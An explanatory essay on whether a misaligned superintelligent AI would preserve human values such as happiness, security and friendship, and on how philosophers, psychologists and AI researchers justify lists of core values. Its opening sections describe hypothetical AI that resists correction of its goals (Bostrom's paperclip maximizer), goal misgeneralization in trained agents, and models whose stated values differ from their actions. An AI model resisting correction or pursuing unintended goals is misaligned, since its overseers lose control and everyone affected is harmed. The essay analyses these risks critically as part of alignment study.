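# Would a misaligned advanced AI preserve human values, and how can core values be justified?

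## What does it mean for an AI to preserve or lose a human value?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their makers, or humanity at large, would want them to pursue. Much of the literature concerns AI that does not exist yet, which would be more capable than people in nearly every field and powerful enough to reshape the world. If such a system had goals of its own, the future might contain little of what people now care about most, such as happiness, security and close relationships. How much would remain is partly a question about machines and partly about value. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece over which things are good for their own sake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts, and anyone who claims that an AI would destroy human values takes a position in that argument.

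### Final values and instrumental goals

Someone whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin. If the drug would kill her, they would want to keep it from her, but would still want her to live. Her life is a *final value* for them, something they value for its own sake (alignment writers also say "terminal value"). Giving her penicillin is an *instrumental goal*, something they pursue only because it helps bring about something else.

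The example comes from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay that also turns the distinction into a small calculation. An idealized decision-maker has a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) and a list of actions (give penicillin, withhold it). A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function P gives the chance of each outcome after each action. The decision-maker scores an action by its expected utility,

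EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action),

and takes the action with the highest score. Let her survival have utility 1 and her death utility 0, and let her chance of survival be 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. The two actions then score 0.9 and 0.3. Penicillin has no utility of its own anywhere in this calculation; all its worth comes from the probabilities. Swap the two chances of survival and the decision-maker withholds the drug, although the utility function is exactly what it was.

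People do not neatly separate what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. English uses the same verb for wanting to save a sister and wanting to give her penicillin, and the usual way to tell the two apart is to keep asking why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, helping others in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks what is good about pleasure, the only answer left may be that it just is. The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, though people disagree about where.

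Philosophers traditionally call the stopping point "intrinsic value", the value a thing has in itself. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this term often conflates two contrasts, between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness and between ends and means. The contrast between ends and means is the useful one for AI, because a machine could have as its end something with no goodness in itself. Here, a *core value* is a final value that people hold to be central to human life.

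### An AI with a goal of its own

Saying that an AI has "goals" doesn't have to mean that it has wishes or feelings. As Todd explains in *Why AI won’t do what we want by default*, a chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make a win more likely. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have.

The plainest case is the paperclip maximizer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would bear people no malice, but they would be using matter and energy that could become paperclips. It would also resist correction, because an agent that wants X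 will judge rewriting itself to want Y a bad move if it foresees that this would lead to less X. Bostrom limits this argument to systems with one clearly identified top goal, and he allows that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

The paperclip maximizer is an illustration rather than a forecast. According to the encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example uses paperclips because no one is likely to build such a system and because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example assumes the orthogonality thesis, a disputed claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

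Bostrom's paper also describes a less famous case, in which a superintelligence might create a world that people today would judge desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", where things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Because some values survive in a false utopia and others don't, we need to define what it means for a value to survive. The definition hardly matters in the case of the paperclip maximizer, where all human values are lost together.

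### Three things "preserve" can mean

A human value can be preserved in three senses. The AI may *hold* the value as one of its own final values. Humans may continue to *live by* it, whatever the AI's goals are. Or the value may be *present* in the future in some being, human or not. A value that humans live by is also present, but an AI may hold a value and fail to bring it about, and a value can be present when no humans are left.

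Whether an AI values happiness is a separate question from whether humans remain happy. An AI that cared only about paperclips might for some reason leave one human settlement alone, and the people there could still be happy. An AI that held happiness as a final value might replace humans with other minds that were happier on less energy, leaving a great deal of happiness but no humans to share in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems. They conclude that people will flourish under a superintelligence only if it cares about exactly that. This is a substantive claim about very powerful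 systems that goes beyond the meaning of "preserve", since an AI that leaves the settlement alone is at least conceivable.

People disagree about whether happiness in other minds would make up for the loss of human happiness. Another page of the supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they too care about minds unlike their own, but expect a runaway superintelligence to create a future that is bad even by that standard. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human in shape and never repeat an utterance, and nothing anywhere is conscious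 enough to watch them. That future contains no happiness in any sense of the word, even though the puppets might look happy. The parable explains the worry but gives no evidence about how likely such an outcome is, which depends partly on whether advanced AI would be conscious.

In these cases, happiness can survive without friendship, because friendship takes at least two and people are attached to particular friends. *Value is Complex and Fragile* describes a mind that keeps feeling it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. If the feeling is pleasant, that future contains happiness but no friendship. In one possibility that Yudkowsky and Soares list for an AI that cares about humans a little, the AI separates people so that they cannot kill one another and then grants each of them modest wishes. The more cautious people might live contentedly for a long time, but friendship would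 end unless the wishes supplied new companions.

In the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, which *Varieties of Doom* discusses, people upload their minds into a world run by a superintelligence instructed to satisfy their values "through friendship and ponies". It generates a custom circle of friends for each person, and these friends are full people. The former humans enjoy these friendships, but nothing requires anyone to keep the friends they had before. Anyone who values a particular friend with whom they share a past will see this as a serious loss, though it may not matter to someone who values friendship as a kind of relationship.

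It is also unclear who counts as human. An AI with some preference for keeping humanity might first edit people to suit its other preferences, much as a nature lover with enough power might remove the parasites. It might digitize everyone's brain to save matter. After enough editing, humans would no longer live by the value and only their successors would have it, but it is hard to see where to draw a non-arbitrary line.

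### Understanding a value and caring about it

A system could describe friendship perfectly and predict how a betrayed friend will feel, yet give friendship no weight in its decisions. The penicillin calculation shows why this is consistent. Knowledge of what friendship is and what leads to it belongs in the probability function, while caring about it belongs in the utility function. Better knowledge changes the probability function but can leave the utility function unchanged. A confidence trickster relies on the same separation, since he must understand trust very well to exploit it.

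*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the separation between understanding values and caring about them does not apply to large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. It argues that these models learn by imitating human argument, which carries values along with facts, so their training favours answers that are both correct and good. In its example, a model told to improve a paperclip factory might investigate new molecular materials, but would at no point suggest feeding the factory with human flesh. This is a plausible description of how these systems typically answer, but it does not show that understanding and caring would stay together under further training of a different kind. "At no point" is also a strong claim to infer from how a system learned. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the weaker and more defensible claim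 that a system can know what honesty means and be unmoved by it, but is more likely to end up with motives built from human concepts if it acquires those concepts very early in its development.

A model's statements about its values are a poor guide to its behavior. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading language models and 55 people a standard questionnaire about values, then put them through scenarios drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between reported values and the values acted on was only 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found a similar gap across 4,941 scenarios, even when the models reasoned explicitly before acting. Since people show such a gap and still have values, the gap doesn't show that a model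 has none. These results count against inferring a system's motives from its statements, but they don't establish what its motives are.

### Why training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its internal parameters so that behaviour which scores well becomes more common, rather than by writing in its goals line by line. Training therefore selects behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard demonstration, with an agent that learned to play a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still competently reached the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent was rewarded if and only if it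 collected the coin, so the reward was not at fault. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a "training-compatible goal set", which contains all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every situation it met during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both belong to that set, and only the agent's behaviour in a new situation can show which it learned. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but did not make them eager to donate to sperm banks. None of this establishes how far the learned goal will be from the intended one. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks it at random from the compatible ones,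 whereas real training may well favour some of these over others. If language models learn human concepts first and most easily, that would be one such bias, and a welcome one.

### Three questions and how they depend on one another

Which human values would a misaligned AI fail to preserve? What would justify calling a value "core"? Do core values differ in kind from instrumental goals such as acquiring resources?

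Whether people value something as a means or for its own sake helps determine whether a misaligned AI would preserve that value. Survival and resources help with almost any final goal, so an AI would probably pursue them whatever its final goal was. If people valued security only as a means, a misaligned AI might well share a version of that value, though it would seek its own security rather than theirs. If people value friendship for its own sake, the usefulness of friendship would not by itself give the AI a reason to value it in the same way.

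How a core value is justified also affects whether an AI would preserve it. If any good enough reasoner would have to accept the justification and act on it, a more capable AI might come to hold the value on its own. If the justification instead rests on facts about human beings, their needs and their history, an AI could agree with every factual step in the argument and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips.

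What counts as preserving a value also depends on how the value is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes what is good for a particular person from what is good without that qualification. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one may still deny that it is a good thing. If happiness is good wherever it occurs, happy machines would preserve something of value after humans were gone. But if the purpose of a list of core values is that human lives should go well for the humans living them, happy machines would not serve that purpose. The claim of value fragility is that strong optimization (steering the world toward whatever scores highest on some measure) for slightly different values yields a nearly worthless future. If that is true, an AI could hold most of the values on the list and still produce such a future because it lacked one of them.

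## What do lists of core human values contain, and how were they made?

If the lack of a single value could ruin the future, it matters which values are on a list of core values. Philosophers have made these lists by reflecting on what is good in itself. Psychologists have surveyed people in many countries or studied what people need to thrive, and some writers on AI have asked what humanity needs to exist at all. The lists overlap a good deal, but the same word often means different things in different lists.

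### Lists from philosophical reflection

The American philosopher William Frankena (1908–1994) drew up one of the longest lists of things that are supposedly good for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list includes aspects of being alive and well, such as consciousness, activity, health and strength, and pleasant states of mind, from particular pleasures to lasting contentment. It also includes truth, understanding and wisdom; beautiful things and the experience of them; virtue and a fair distribution of good and bad things; and love, friendship and cooperation. The remaining items are freedom, self-expression, achievement, power, peace, security, novelty and the good opinion of others.

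According to the encyclopedia, almost any philosopher who has written on the question could find their own answer on Frankena's list. The list is a good inventory, but it settles very little because it includes nearly everything. Its headings are also broad. Frankena left out communion with God, which some philosophers consider the highest good, because he took it to fall under knowledge and love. The encyclopedia identifies one conspicuous gap, the value of wild nature and of animal species, but concedes that Frankena might claim to have covered these too. If existing headings can cover new items this easily, the length of a list depends partly on how its items are grouped.

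In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing a candidate value by imagining that it exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. A hedonist decides that only pleasure passes. Moore thought nobody thinking clearly could believe this, because it implies that a world of pure pleasure is better than one with very slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. He considered affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things the highest goods. The test is a bad fit for security, which is always somebody's security against something and so is hard to imagine alone.

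W. D. Ross's list, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), has four items: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure in proportion to virtue. Ross left out friendship because he thought mutual love was a blend of two people's good dispositions toward each other, their knowledge of each other, and the pleasure that comes from both. Moore and Ross could therefore agree about how good a friendship is and still disagree about whether to list it separately. This matters if the list is used as a checklist, because virtue, knowledge and pleasure could all exist in a world where nobody has a friend.

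This kind of reflection depends on the judgement of the person doing it. Moore found hedonism absurd, but Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, both careful thinkers, defended it at length. The isolation test gives no way to decide who was right.

### Asking people in many countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out to classify the values that people in all cultures recognize. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. His starting point was three requirements that every society has to meet: individuals have biological needs, people must coordinate with one another, and groups must survive. From these he derived ten basic values:

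- *power*: status, and control over people and resources
- *achievement*: success by the standards of one's society
- *hedonism*: pleasure for oneself
- *stimulation*: excitement and novelty
- *self-direction*: independent thought and action
- *universalism*: tolerance and concern for all people and for nature
- *benevolence*: care for the people one is close to
- *tradition*: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
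- *conformity*: restraint of impulses that would upset or harm others
- *security*: safety, harmony and stability, for oneself, one's relationships and society

Schwartz traced conformity, for example, to the needs for coordination and group survival, because people who live together have to hold back impulses that would hurt others. He traced hedonism to biological need alone, and security and benevolence to all three requirements.

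He then checked whether people's answers fall into the same ten groups. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) reports on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most samples were of schoolteachers or university students. Respondents rated 56 specific values, such as "wealth", "social order" and "true friendship", from 7 (of supreme importance) to −1 (opposed to their values). For each sample, the researchers drew a map that placed values with similar rating patterns close together, then looked for regions that matched the ten groups. All ten groups had their own region in 29% of samples. In 84%, each group either had its own region or shared one with a group that Schwartz had expected to be next to it.

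This procedure could count against a proposed value. Schwartz tested an eleventh value, spirituality, which included inner harmony and meaning in life. It formed a region in only 42% of samples even after he loosened the criterion, and he concluded that it was unreliable across cultures. Local researchers also added values they thought were missing, and with one partial exception (good citizenship, among Polish teachers) these fell into the existing groups. But the people drawing the boundaries knew which ten values they hoped to find. At least two judges checked each map for unexpected groupings, which helps, but drawing the boundaries still left room for judgement.

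Schwartz himself had called the division into ten values "arbitrary", because he thinks values shade into one another like colours on a colour wheel. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the wheel into 19 values instead and tested the new version on 6,059 people in 10 countries. They split security into personal security (one's own safety) and societal security (order and stability in society). One reason was earlier research in Italy, Spain and Germany, which found that people who cared a lot about societal security were much more likely to think immigration has bad consequences, whereas concern for personal security did not predict that opinion. Anyone asking whether "security" would survive under an AI would have to say which kind they mean.

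Friendship and love were grouped less consistently than most items in Schwartz's original samples. "True friendship" fell within benevolence in 65% of the samples and "mature love" in 53%, while 44 of the 56 items fell where he expected in at least 75%. Happiness had no item of its own, though "pleasure" and "enjoying life" did. Psychologists who work with these values tend to treat happiness as something that values help to explain. *Values and Subjective Well-Being* describes one perspective, that well-being comes from attaining the goals one values, whatever they are. On that view, happiness would result from attaining the things on the list and would not need to be listed itself.

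We cannot tell from the survey which of the ten values people want for their own sake. Schwartz divided the questionnaire into "terminal" and "instrumental" values, but he was following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who defined an instrumental value as a way of behaving, such as being honest, rather than a mere means. Even this division did not show up in people's answers. When another researcher asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 16 values in both terminal and instrumental form (such as "honesty" and "honest"), the ratings were virtually the same. Rokeach also recognized that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another one.

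There is more agreement about which values come first. A summary on the website Good Medicine quotes a ranking based on representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. Surveys of teachers in 56 nations and students in 54 produced the same ranking. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism rank highest, security and hedonism fall in the middle, and power, tradition and stimulation rank lowest. But the importance people give a value depends on their circumstances. Schwartz points out in *Basic Human Values* that people usually give more importance to values they can easily attain. The reverse is true of security and power, which people who live through economic hardship or social upheaval rate higher than those who live in comfort. Security may rank in the middle partly because many respondents were safe when they answered. Even a stable ranking of what people value doesn't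 establish what they should value.

The wording of the questions also affects which values they measure. *RECSM Working Paper Number 9*, a critique of a later questionnaire for the same ten values, points out that respondents could read an item meant to measure power as a goal they would like to achieve, in which case it measures achievement. In one statistical analysis, the item about being rich grouped with achievement.

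### What people need in order to flourish

Researchers who study needs try to allow for the fact that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, names three basic psychological needs. *Autonomy* is acting by one's own choice, *competence* is being effective at what one does, and *relatedness* is feeling close to other people and cared for by them. According to the theory, people who lack close ties do worse even if they say they don't want any. The theory treats happiness as part of the evidence for a need rather than as a need itself, because researchers identify needs partly by checking whether meeting them improves well-being. This method assumes that well-being matters.

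Other theories in this field give somewhat different lists. A 2026 review, *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, compares self-determination theory with three other frameworks and finds that they overlap on positive emotion, meaningful engagement and good relationships. They differ on whether to include virtue and physical health.

The largest current project is the Global Flourishing Study, whose organizers intend to follow the same people for five years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, define flourishing as the degree to which every part of a person's life is going well, including the person's community and surroundings. They admit there is no unique way to divide up "all aspects of a person's life". Their main index has six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People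 answer two questions for each domain on a scale from 0 to 10.

Tyler VanderWeele, the Harvard epidemiologist who devised the index, chose the first five domains because nearly everyone wants them and people generally regard them as ends in themselves. He added financial and material security as a means of keeping the other five over time, as *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* explains. In the 2025 paper, VanderWeele and colleagues take no side on whether money is part of well-being or only a cause of it, so they give results both with and without the financial questions. Without them, Indonesia (8.47), Mexico (8.19) and the Philippines (8.11) have the highest averages and Japan (5.93) has the lowest. With them, Israel overtakes Mexico for second place and Brazil drops from ninth to fifteenth.

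These figures come from 202,898 people in 22 countries, with samples designed to represent each country's adults. Average flourishing was 7.03 among people under 50 and 7.36 among those aged 80 or over. Married people averaged 7.34 and divorced people 6.85, but in India and Tanzania married people reported lower flourishing than single people. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, and those who never went averaged 6.86. *A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing* found that men scored only 0.07 higher than women overall, and that women scored higher in nine countries. These are all associations, so marriage may help people flourish, or flourishing people may be more likely to marry and stay married.

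Mainland China has since joined the study, bringing the total to 207,919 people. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026) report in *Cohort update* that 62.0% of participants answered the second annual survey and 53.6% the third. In Hong Kong, only 12.9% answered the third. People who stayed after the first survey were older and better educated than those who left, and the statistical weighting did not fully correct for education. This dropout affects claims about how people change over time more than it affects the first-year results.

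The index has a more basic limit as a source for a list of core values, because it measures how people are doing rather than what they value. A high score for relationships means that someone is content with their relationships, not that relationships matter more to them than health. The researchers asked how much participants valued the various domains in a separate, shorter survey between the first two annual ones.

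Answers to a question like that may be hard to interpret. In *An exploration of perceptions of flourishing and social determinants of health*, an interview study of students in the health professions, some participants gave little weight to domains in which they already felt secure because they could take them for granted, while others gave such domains a lot of weight because everything else depended on them.

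The domains also depend on the questions used to measure them. "Financial security" covers worry about monthly expenses and worry about safety, food or housing. Half of the score for "character" comes from a question about giving up happiness now for greater happiness later, which many people would call prudence. Even similar questions can correlate differently with flourishing. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, an analysis of the study's data, compares a question about satisfaction with one that asks people to place their life on a ladder from worst to best possible.

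In *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, members of the public in five nations chose the statements that best reflected flourishing, and no statement won a majority. The ten highest-ranked included quality of sleep, a sense of worth, and freedom from excessive worry.

### A list made for AI

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, wanted a list that AI developers could build on. Developers often try to make language models helpful, harmless and honest, and Hou and Green object that these words are underspecified: helpful or harmless with respect to what? To answer this, they ask what humanity needs in order to exist, and they arrive at five values:

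- *survival*, which takes food, shelter, health and protection from disaster
- *sustainable intergenerational existence*, which takes children and an environment they can live in
- *society*, because people cannot survive alone
- *education*, because each generation has to replace the skills of the last
- *truth*, or at least beliefs that are true enough to live by

"Harmless" can then mean not threatening any of the five values. They apply to humanity as a group, so an individual can choose not to have children without going against them.

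Hou and Green's central argument is by contradiction. They claim that if humanity chose the opposite of one of the five values, such as ignorance over education, humans would go extinct and nobody would be left to value anything. They also draw support from Aristotle, Confucius and others, and they sort the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals under the five values. One goal falls under education and none under truth, although they argue that all the goals assume truth.

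This method identifies what people need in order to keep valuing things, but they may not value those preconditions for their own sake. Friendship requires breathable air, for example, but few people value air for its own sake. The list is also too permissive on its own, since a joyless society that fed itself, raised and taught its children, and maintained accurate knowledge would satisfy all five values. Hou and Green say that the values can also be construed "more maximally" as the foundation of human flourishing, but even on that reading the list does not include happiness itself.

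### Where happiness, security and relationships appear

| List | Happiness | Security | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankena | Pleasures, happiness, contentment (final values) | Peace and security (final values) | Affection, love, friendship, cooperation (final values) |
| Moore | Enjoyment, mainly as part of larger goods (final value) | Absent | Affection between people (final value) |
| Ross | Pleasure (final value) | Absent | Mutual love, as a blend of other goods (final value) |
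| Schwartz | Hedonism (guiding goal based on biological need) | Security (guiding goal based on all three requirements) | Mostly benevolence, with family security under security (guiding goals based on all three requirements) |
| Self-determination theory | Not a need, but evidence that needs are met | Absent | Relatedness (need) |
| Global Flourishing Study | Happiness and life satisfaction (final value) | Financial and material security (means, or part of well-being) | Close relationships (final value) |
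| Hou and Green | Absent | Survival is the closest (precondition) | Family and community, under society and intergenerational existence (preconditions) |

Of the three, only relationships appear in every row, and the lists differ about what is valuable in them. Frankena values friendship for its own sake. Hou and Green want to protect families, partnerships and communities because these help to preserve society, and they do not single out friendship. The meaning of security varies more, from freedom from money worries and want in the Global Flourishing Study to a meaning that includes national security and social order in Schwartz's survey.

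Knowledge or truth is another frequent entry. It appears in the lists of Frankena, Ross, and Hou and Green. Schwartz divides it between curiosity, which he puts under self-direction, and wisdom, which he puts under universalism. Moore, unlike the other philosophers, thought knowledge had little or no value by itself and mattered mainly as a part of larger goods. Some items appear only in lists made by one method. Only Schwartz gives tradition and conformity separate entries, and only Hou and Green list the continuation of humanity across generations. Meaning is a whole domain in the Global Flourishing Study, but Schwartz tried to build a value around it and failed.

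Frankena's list gives power and security the same status as love and beauty. Schwartz's ten values include power alongside benevolence, also without setting it apart. Yet people often want power and security as a means to other things.

The lists are not independent of one another, so a value's recurrence across them is weaker evidence that it is core than it would be if each group had started from nothing. Schwartz built on earlier psychologists' surveys, and Rokeach had taken his 36 values partly from the existing literature and partly from interviews in Michigan. The Global Flourishing Study bases its divisions of mental well-being on an old philosophical division of the mind into emotions, intellect and will. Hou and Green found all five of their values in a single passage of Thomas Aquinas.

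## What can justify calling something a core value?

A value that appears on many lists is popular, but everyone who made a list could have made the same mistake. Gabriel (2020) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI cannot become ethical just by learning from the choices people already make, because what people do and believe does not determine what they ought to do. Justifying a value on a list therefore takes further argument. The main candidates appeal to considered judgment, human nature, what people would want on reflection, agreement between people with different outlooks, or what humanity needs in order to exist.

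### Considered judgment

Moore's isolation test relies on considered judgment. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he explains that imagining a thing entirely alone guards against two mistakes, one of which is to suppose that anything we cannot do without must be good in itself. Moore thought designers of utopias make this mistake about freedom. Perhaps nothing very good can exist without freedom, but he held that it has no value alone.

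The second mistake is to suppose that if one part of something is worthless by itself, all the value must lie in the other parts. Moore sees little value in feeling the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without being aware of any notes, or in hearing the notes and feeling nothing, but he counts the two together among the best things in life. He calls such combinations organic unities. If he is right, a friendship could be worth far more than the pleasure in it, even if pleasure were the only part with any value of its own.

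Ross preferred to compare two worlds. In *The Right and the Good*, he imagines two with equal amounts of pleasure, but in one people are virtuous and in the other they are vicious. If the first is better, virtue must have some value besides the pleasure it brings. This method suits security better than Moore's does, because it doesn't require imagining security existing alone. People in two worlds could live equally long, healthy and happy lives, but in the first they are well protected, while in the second they are in constant danger without knowing it and happen never to come to harm. Someone who thinks neither world is better values security only as a means, and it is hard to be sure that the first is better.

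Defenders of this approach can point out that every argument for a value needs some premise about value, so judgment has to come in somewhere. But the dispute between Moore and the hedonists shows how far such judgments can differ. Moore wrote that probably nobody who had asked himself the question had ever doubted that personal affection is good in itself, but hedonists do doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought even pleasure was only *prima facie* good (good unless something counts against it), because some pleasures, such as pleasure in cruelty, are bad.

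### Human nature

Perfectionists hold that a good human life develops the capacities that make us human. Aristotle thought that these include reason and life in a community, so knowledge and friendship are good because they are part of living well as a human being. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a modern version based on our bodily nature and our capacity for rational thought and action, which does not count pleasure as a separate good.

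This approach explains what the items on a list have in common, and why a list for another species might look different. But human nature also includes capacities for cruelty and deceit. A perfectionist who counts only the admirable capacities relies on a judgment about which ones are admirable, and the appeal to nature was supposed to replace that judgment. Counting only uniquely human traits doesn't help much, because some of them, such as gambling, aren't admirable either.

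### What people would want on reflection

Another idea is that things are good for people because they want them. This explains why a value matters to the person who holds it, but Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on people's actual choices. People sometimes want things that harm them, as with addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may want less than they deserve.

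Defenders of this approach therefore appeal to *values on reflection*, what someone would value after learning more and removing inconsistencies. Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes converged. Programmers would not have to write a list of values in advance, so they would avoid fixing the errors of their time into the AI. A list written in ancient Athens might have left slavery in place, even if Athenians might have rejected it after learning more and thinking about it for longer.

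Nobody knows how far people's wishes would converge. It is also unclear how to idealize them. The method could change the result, since a person who reflects alone may reach different conclusions from one who argues with neighbours. More information might not correct a bad goal. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming others. Gabriel's milder example is a person who spends their life counting blades of grass at the expense of their health and relationships. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, think that reason can also rule out worthless ends. But they disagree about which ends those are, and deciding requires the value judgments that reflection was meant to make unnecessary.

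### Agreement between people who disagree

Gabriel, following the political philosopher John Rawls, thinks that even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument. If they built the theory into a powerful AI anyway, they would be imposing it on people who reasonably rejected it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*.

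Human rights are his main example. One person supports them because human life is sacred, another because they form part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they have a good record of preventing harm. All three can agree that people deserve protection from violence. They may also agree that everyone is entitled to food, shelter, health care and education.

Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities in a similar way in *Women and Human Development* (2000). A capability is something a person is really able to do or be. Her list includes bodily integrity, which covers safety from assault, and affiliation, which covers living with and caring about others. She argues that governments should guarantee each capability but let people decide whether to use it, so policy has not failed if someone who could have friends chooses to live alone. This makes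 the list easier to accept for people with different ideas of a good life.

People can agree on a principle's name but disagree about what it requires. Gabriel describes a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed substantially over what these principles meant and how to apply them. More of the documents came from companies and private industry than from any other source, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in writing them. Human rights also involve a trade-off, since rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many choices open, whereas rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

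Gabriel considers two other procedures. The first is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, under which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, under some human control. He thinks they might also insist that it benefit the worst off most. The second procedure is to add up people's views, as in a vote. Work in social choice theory, beginning with Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, shows that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one will violate some very mild conditions that a reasonable rule should meet.

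These procedures are meant to be fair to the people who will have to live with the result. They don't show that anything is good for its own sake, because people can agree to protect something that each of them wants only as a means.

### Necessity for human existence

Hou and Green's argument from necessity, unlike an appeal to agreement, is meant to bind even people who reject their five values. In an appendix, they argue that choosing the opposite of any of the five would be absurd. Humans are the only creatures known to make moral evaluations, so valuing human extinction means valuing the end of moral evaluation, which they call a contradiction. They argue that even choosing falsehood would lead to extinction, because people would drink poison and jump off cliffs.

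The contradiction is doubtful. A person can want a later state in which they want nothing, as when someone wants a dreamless sleep. Wanting this for all humanity would be terrible, but we need a different argument to show why. The choice between a value and its opposite is also too narrow. People who didn't care about truth for its own sake would still check whether a mushroom was poisonous, because they wanted to live.

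Even if humanity needs all five things, concluding that they are good in themselves would be the first of Moore's two mistakes. The argument does establish the weaker but still useful claim that anyone who values anything about a continuing human future has reason to protect what that future depends on. Hou and Green accept that their theory centres on humans. They are willing to consider whether a conscious AI could be another source of moral value, but not in a way that undercuts the value of humans. They also concede that the five values could be reduced to three or even one.

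### Happiness, security and relationships

These approaches give different verdicts on the same three values.

| Justification | Happiness | Security | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered judgment | Good for its own sake, with exceptions such as pleasure in cruelty | Doubtful as a final value | Among the greatest goods for Moore, a blend of other goods for Ross |
| Human nature | Accompanies a good life, but is not its basis | A condition for developing one's capacities | Part of a social creature's good |
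| Reflection | Final if people would still want it for its own sake | Final only if people would want it even where it made no other difference | Final if people would want real friends and not just the feeling of having them |
| Agreement | Left to each person to pursue | Strong support for protection from violence | Support for the freedom and ability to form them |
| Necessity | No direct support | Needed as a means to survival | Needed as a means to raising children and maintaining society |

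Security has the clearest support from agreement and necessity, but neither can show that it is valuable for its own sake. Counting it as a core value, and not only a precondition, takes another argument. One possible argument is that being able to rely on the future is itself part of living well. But that describes a *feeling* of safety or a settled way of life, and an unnoticed danger that never materializes might affect neither.

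Happiness is almost the opposite case. Most people accept without argument that it is good, but humanity could survive without much of it. A government or an AI that tried to make everyone happy by its own standard could also easily override other things people want.

Several of these approaches place a high value on relationships, but for different reasons. A perfectionist values friendship as part of human life, whereas Hou and Green's argument supports family only for what it does for society. If something else did this just as well, their argument would give no reason to regret losing the family. Hedonists also treat relationships as a means, valuing friendship highly but only for the happiness it brings.

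### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known test of hedonism. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in for life, which would make no sense if happiness were all that mattered. He argues that we want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

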